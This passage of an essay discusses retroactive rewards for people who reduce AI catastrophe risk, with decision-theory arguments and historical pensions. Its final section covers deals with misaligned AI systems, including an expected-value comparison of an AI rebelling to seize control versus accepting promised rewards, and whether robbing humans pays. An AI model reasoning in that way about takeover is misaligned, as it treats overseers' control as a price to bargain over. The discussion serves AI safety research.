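The critic replied that this would not deter most gamblers. Suppose an engineer switches on a new AI that she thinks has an 80 percent chance of killing everyone, mostly because she doesn't know whether her method works. There may be a 20 percent chance that the method is sound and succeeds in 99 percent of branches, and an 80 percent chance that it is unsound and fails in 99 percent. If she survives, the method was about 96 percent likely to have been sound, so the judges will probably find that she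 endangered only one branch in 100 and let her keep nearly everything. If the danger were instead random across branches, like the roll of a die, four-fifths of the branches would end and she would keep a fifth of her share in the rest.

The critic concluded that rewards should depend on the results that the evidence at the time justified expecting. By that standard, someone who chooses plan A has made survival 5 percentage points less likely and deserves no reward for it, even if the plan succeeds. The judges must also ignore how confident she felt, or they will reward overconfidence. This would be hard for judges who were not there, and she has to predict today that they will manage it.

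### What would count as a substantial reward

In a separate discussion, someone asked how to plan responsibly for retirement if property might not survive the arrival of very capable AI. He wondered whether to build social and political capital or make sure that future people and AIs could see what he had done. An optimist told him not to worry much about being noticed, because a superintelligent civilisation would be good at working out who had helped. The optimist expected to spend some of his own resources on incentives for people in the past, and thought many others would want to do the same.

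The optimist also spoke of simulating the past to find out who had helped. Another reader asked whether this would recreate the suffering of everyone in it. The optimist thought it acceptable for simulated people to suffer a little for a better long-term future, though he was not certain. He expected to be much wiser before he had to decide, and thought there would be other ways to identify who had helped.

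The questioner was unconvinced. He said he would feel much better if an AI company, a government or anyone else likely to control a large part of the future had mentioned a rate of reward. He had in mind at least 10⁻⁸ of all reachable resources for each *microdoom* averted, meaning each one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of doom. At that rate, the later civilisation would give up 1 percent of those resources for a reduction in the chance of doom from 100 percent to zero.

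This rate is 1 percent of the value that the help adds, which is low compared with the 20 percent that the later party repays in the running example. But the rewards would still be enormous. Ord's figures for cosmic expansion imply about 15 billion reachable galaxies, so averting each microdoom would earn 150 of them. If a typical safety researcher averts 31 microdooms in a career, as assumed in one rough calculation, she would receive about 4,650 galaxies. An equal division of the reachable galaxies among everyone alive today would give each person about two.

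Suppose a later civilisation has a policy of paying this much, and would have had a 50 percent chance of coming into existence without the extra help that the policy attracts. By the sensitivity condition, it gains on average if more than one in 200 of the microdooms it pays for would not otherwise have been averted. In the running example, by contrast, more than a fifth of the help has to depend on the policy. A reward that takes so little from the later civilisation can be worthwhile even if nearly all safety workers would have done the same work for nothing.

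But the calculation includes futures in which the later civilisation never exists. If that civilisation treats its own survival as settled, it will see only the resources it gives up to provide the reward. The policy could also make survival less likely if the reward attracts risk-takers.

The optimist eventually estimated about a 70 percent chance that, after a good transition, future civilisations would spend "a decent amount" of resources on rewarding people retroactively. This estimate does not include the rate that was demanded, and what one person considers decent could be far below 10⁻⁸ per microdoom. He thought the arguments about rational choice made such rewards more likely, but he also relied on ordinary human feelings about good work.

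One skeptic offered to test this optimism by selling shares in his future prizes to anyone who thought they would be worth at least 1 percent of the good he did. He doubted anyone would buy, because people working on AI safety had more urgent uses for their money.

### How past societies have paid

The doubter supported his case with an AI-written survey of history. According to the survey, societies often honor past benefactors symbolically but rarely pay them. Scientists get statues, but their descendants receive no continuing payments. National heroes such as Thomas Jefferson died in debt. Benefits for war veterans are immediate or contractual. The few large payments for past events, such as those to Holocaust survivors and to Japanese Americans interned during the Second World War, compensate victims rather than reward heroes.

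The survey is right about the reparations, but several of its other claims are wrong or misleading. It lists Marie Curie among scientists whose descendants received nothing lasting, but in 1923 the French parliament voted her a pension of 40,000 francs a year that she could pass on to her daughters. The parliament had already given Louis Pasteur a pension that would pass to his wife and then to his children. The British Parliament paid Edward Jenner £10,000 in 1802 and another £20,000 in 1807 for introducing smallpox vaccination.

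Jefferson did die deeply in debt in 1826, and the legislatures of South Carolina and Louisiana then each gave his daughter $10,000. In 1818, 35 years after the Revolutionary War ended, Congress granted pensions to poor veterans of the war, and in 1832 it extended them to many more veterans. Even the GI Bill, which the survey mentions as a contractual benefit, became law in June 1944, when millions of those it covered were already serving.

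A reward for past service can go to people the contributor didn't choose, as happened with Admiral Nelson. Before he died at the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805, he asked his country to provide for Emma Hamilton, the woman he loved. The government gave her nothing. Nelson's brother became an earl, and Parliament granted the title a pension of £5,000 a year, which the family drew for more than a century. Someone who helps in the hope of a future reward has to predict what form it will take as well as whether it will come.

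Large rewards after the fact are therefore less rare than the survey suggests. But the recipients in these examples were all famous people or large groups of voters, so we can infer little about how often ordinary helpers are rewarded. Most of the payers also had ordinary reasons to pay. Britain was still at war with Napoleon when it rewarded Nelson's family, and it wanted other officers to fight as he had. A pension for a scientist encourages younger scientists in the same country. After an AI transition, there may be no such reason to pay, since people who have already made AI safe do not need anyone to do it again.

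The two sides also disagreed about the comparison with workplaces. The optimist said that any workplace would claim to reward good work after the fact, and that refusing because it was a one-time achievement would seem mildly sociopathic. Another reader replied that he knew of no workplace that rewards people who have already left. Employers reward current staff to keep them and get more work out of them. The doubter added that workers can count on an employer's fear of losing its reputation. He said the comparison would hold only if the US government had already announced that it would give galaxies to people who did a great deal of good.

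The optimist thought it mattered more that people act in good faith even when they expect no further dealings. If everyone cheated on the last round, cooperation would collapse from the end backwards, as it does among Samuelson's bakers when they know which generation will be the last. The optimist pointed out that real people clearly do not behave this way. The doubter accepted that people have a norm against cheating on the last round, but thought they have it because being trustworthy is useful. He did not think the norm would lead them to reward favours that nobody had asked them to return.

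### What later agents may believe

The optimist expected smarter agents to naturally reject causal decision theory. He compared the case for incentives that influence past behavior to the case for evolution, which people tend to accept as they learn more.

A critic answered that intelligence is not the same as skill in philosophy. He said that millions of people are more intelligent than he is, but as far as he knew none of them had come up with anything like functional decision theory or updateless choice, or taken much interest in it. Supporters of these theories are a small group within one tradition of philosophy, and they disagree about what the theories recommend here. Nobody can calculate the answer, because nobody has fully formalised the theories. The optimist replied that if people today are getting it wrong, that is more reason to expect much smarter people to do better.

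Philosophers are divided on Newcomb's problem, the best-known test. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 39 percent of respondents accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes, and 31 percent towards taking one. In their 2009 survey, the figures were 31 and 21 percent, and the small group of specialists in decision theory favoured both boxes by about two to one. In 2009, at least, the people who had studied the question most did not lean the way the optimist expects.

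If AIs will make the decisions after the transition, AI systems might be a better guide. In 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about problems similar to Newcomb's. Decision theorists all agree on the answers to some of the questions but disagree about the rest. Language models varied widely in their answers to the disputed questions, but those that did better on the uncontroversial ones tended to lean towards evidential decision theory.

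We can't infer from either result how many later agents would reward past helpers, because a follower of evidential decision theory takes one box in Newcomb's problem but keeps the 20 in the running example. It would be better to ask philosophers and language models whether they would pay at the hitchhiker's cash machine, and whether they would still pay if they had not existed when the driver stopped.

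The critic's remaining doubt was more about today's helpers than the later agents. Even if everyone agrees that causal decision theory is wrong, it might still be true under the correct theory that rewarding people who lived before the transition gives them almost no incentive to help, because they understand too little about who will reward them. The optimist thought this was possible but unlikely.

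His 70 percent estimate shows why the doubt is serious. He based it on general ideas about how clever and decent agents behave, and would have reached the same figure whether or not the civilisation that emerges is generous. A safety worker can reasonably act on this present expectation, but the later civilisation's actual generosity does not influence her decision to help.

The connection could be closer if the transition comes soon, because some of the people in charge afterwards would be alive today. The optimist has said that he intends to reward past helpers, and people who know him can judge whether he means it, much as the driver judged the hitchhiker. But his statement is also a kind of promise, and breaking it would hurt his reputation. The more openly future rewarders announce their plans, the more the arrangement resembles ordinary trade.

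### Promising payment to AI systems

Another group of proposals reverses the roles, so that an AI system helps people now and people repay it after the transition. The AI then acts first and has to decide whether to trust its makers.

In 2025 Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris proposed making deals with AI systems that are too weak to seize control but have aims their makers did not intend. Such a system may soon be replaced by a successor with different aims, so it has little to gain by waiting. People could offer it a share of future resources in return for revealing its aims or working honestly on safety.

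Suppose the AI thinks it has a 5 percent chance of taking over if it rebels, and that taking over would be worth 100 to it. Rebelling then has an expected value of 5. If people promise it a reward worth 20, it should accept the deal as long as it thinks they are more than 25 percent likely to survive, stay in control and keep their promise. The AI has to believe the offer, but it does not have to predict a reward that nobody has announced. Finnveden argued the same year that AI developers should therefore be honest with their systems, at least in settings the systems can recognise. Developers often test models in invented situations, and a model that has seen many invented offers has little reason to believe a real one.

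The promise doesn't entirely remove the old difficulty either. The AI may have been switched off long before people are due to reward it after the transition. Unless a court enforces the promise or other AI systems are watching, those people are in the same position as any later party that has already received its 100.

Developers could avoid this by rewarding an AI system immediately, so that it does not have to trust anyone's future conduct. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving a system what it wants when its unintended wishes take few resources to fulfil. Once satisfied, the system might concentrate on helping with safety and strategy work that people find hard to check. But developers still have to hope that it will help, since it already has what it wanted. The post presents this as a backup and says that developers should first try to avoid creating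 unintended motives.

AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) presents an argument for relying on an institution instead of a promise. Assadi wants people to give AI systems property rights so that they come to depend on the same rules that protect human owners. Killing or robbing humans would then damage an arrangement that is extremely valuable to the AIs.

Part of the argument is that an AI that helps rob humans may fear being robbed next. Suppose it owns 50 units of wealth, which are safe for now, and could take 20 more from people. If the theft adds more than about a 29 percent chance that stronger AIs will later take everything it has, it does better on average by leaving people alone. This reasoning doesn't require the AI to feel grateful to anyone or to care what people predicted about it.

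As with Samuelson's notes, much depends on whether each owner expects someone to come after it. An AI that nothing could surpass would have less to fear from a successor, though Assadi argues that even such an AI might not abolish human property. If he is right, people who owned things before the transition would keep them, but this would give no new claim on the future to a safety worker who averted 31 microdooms over her career and saved no money.
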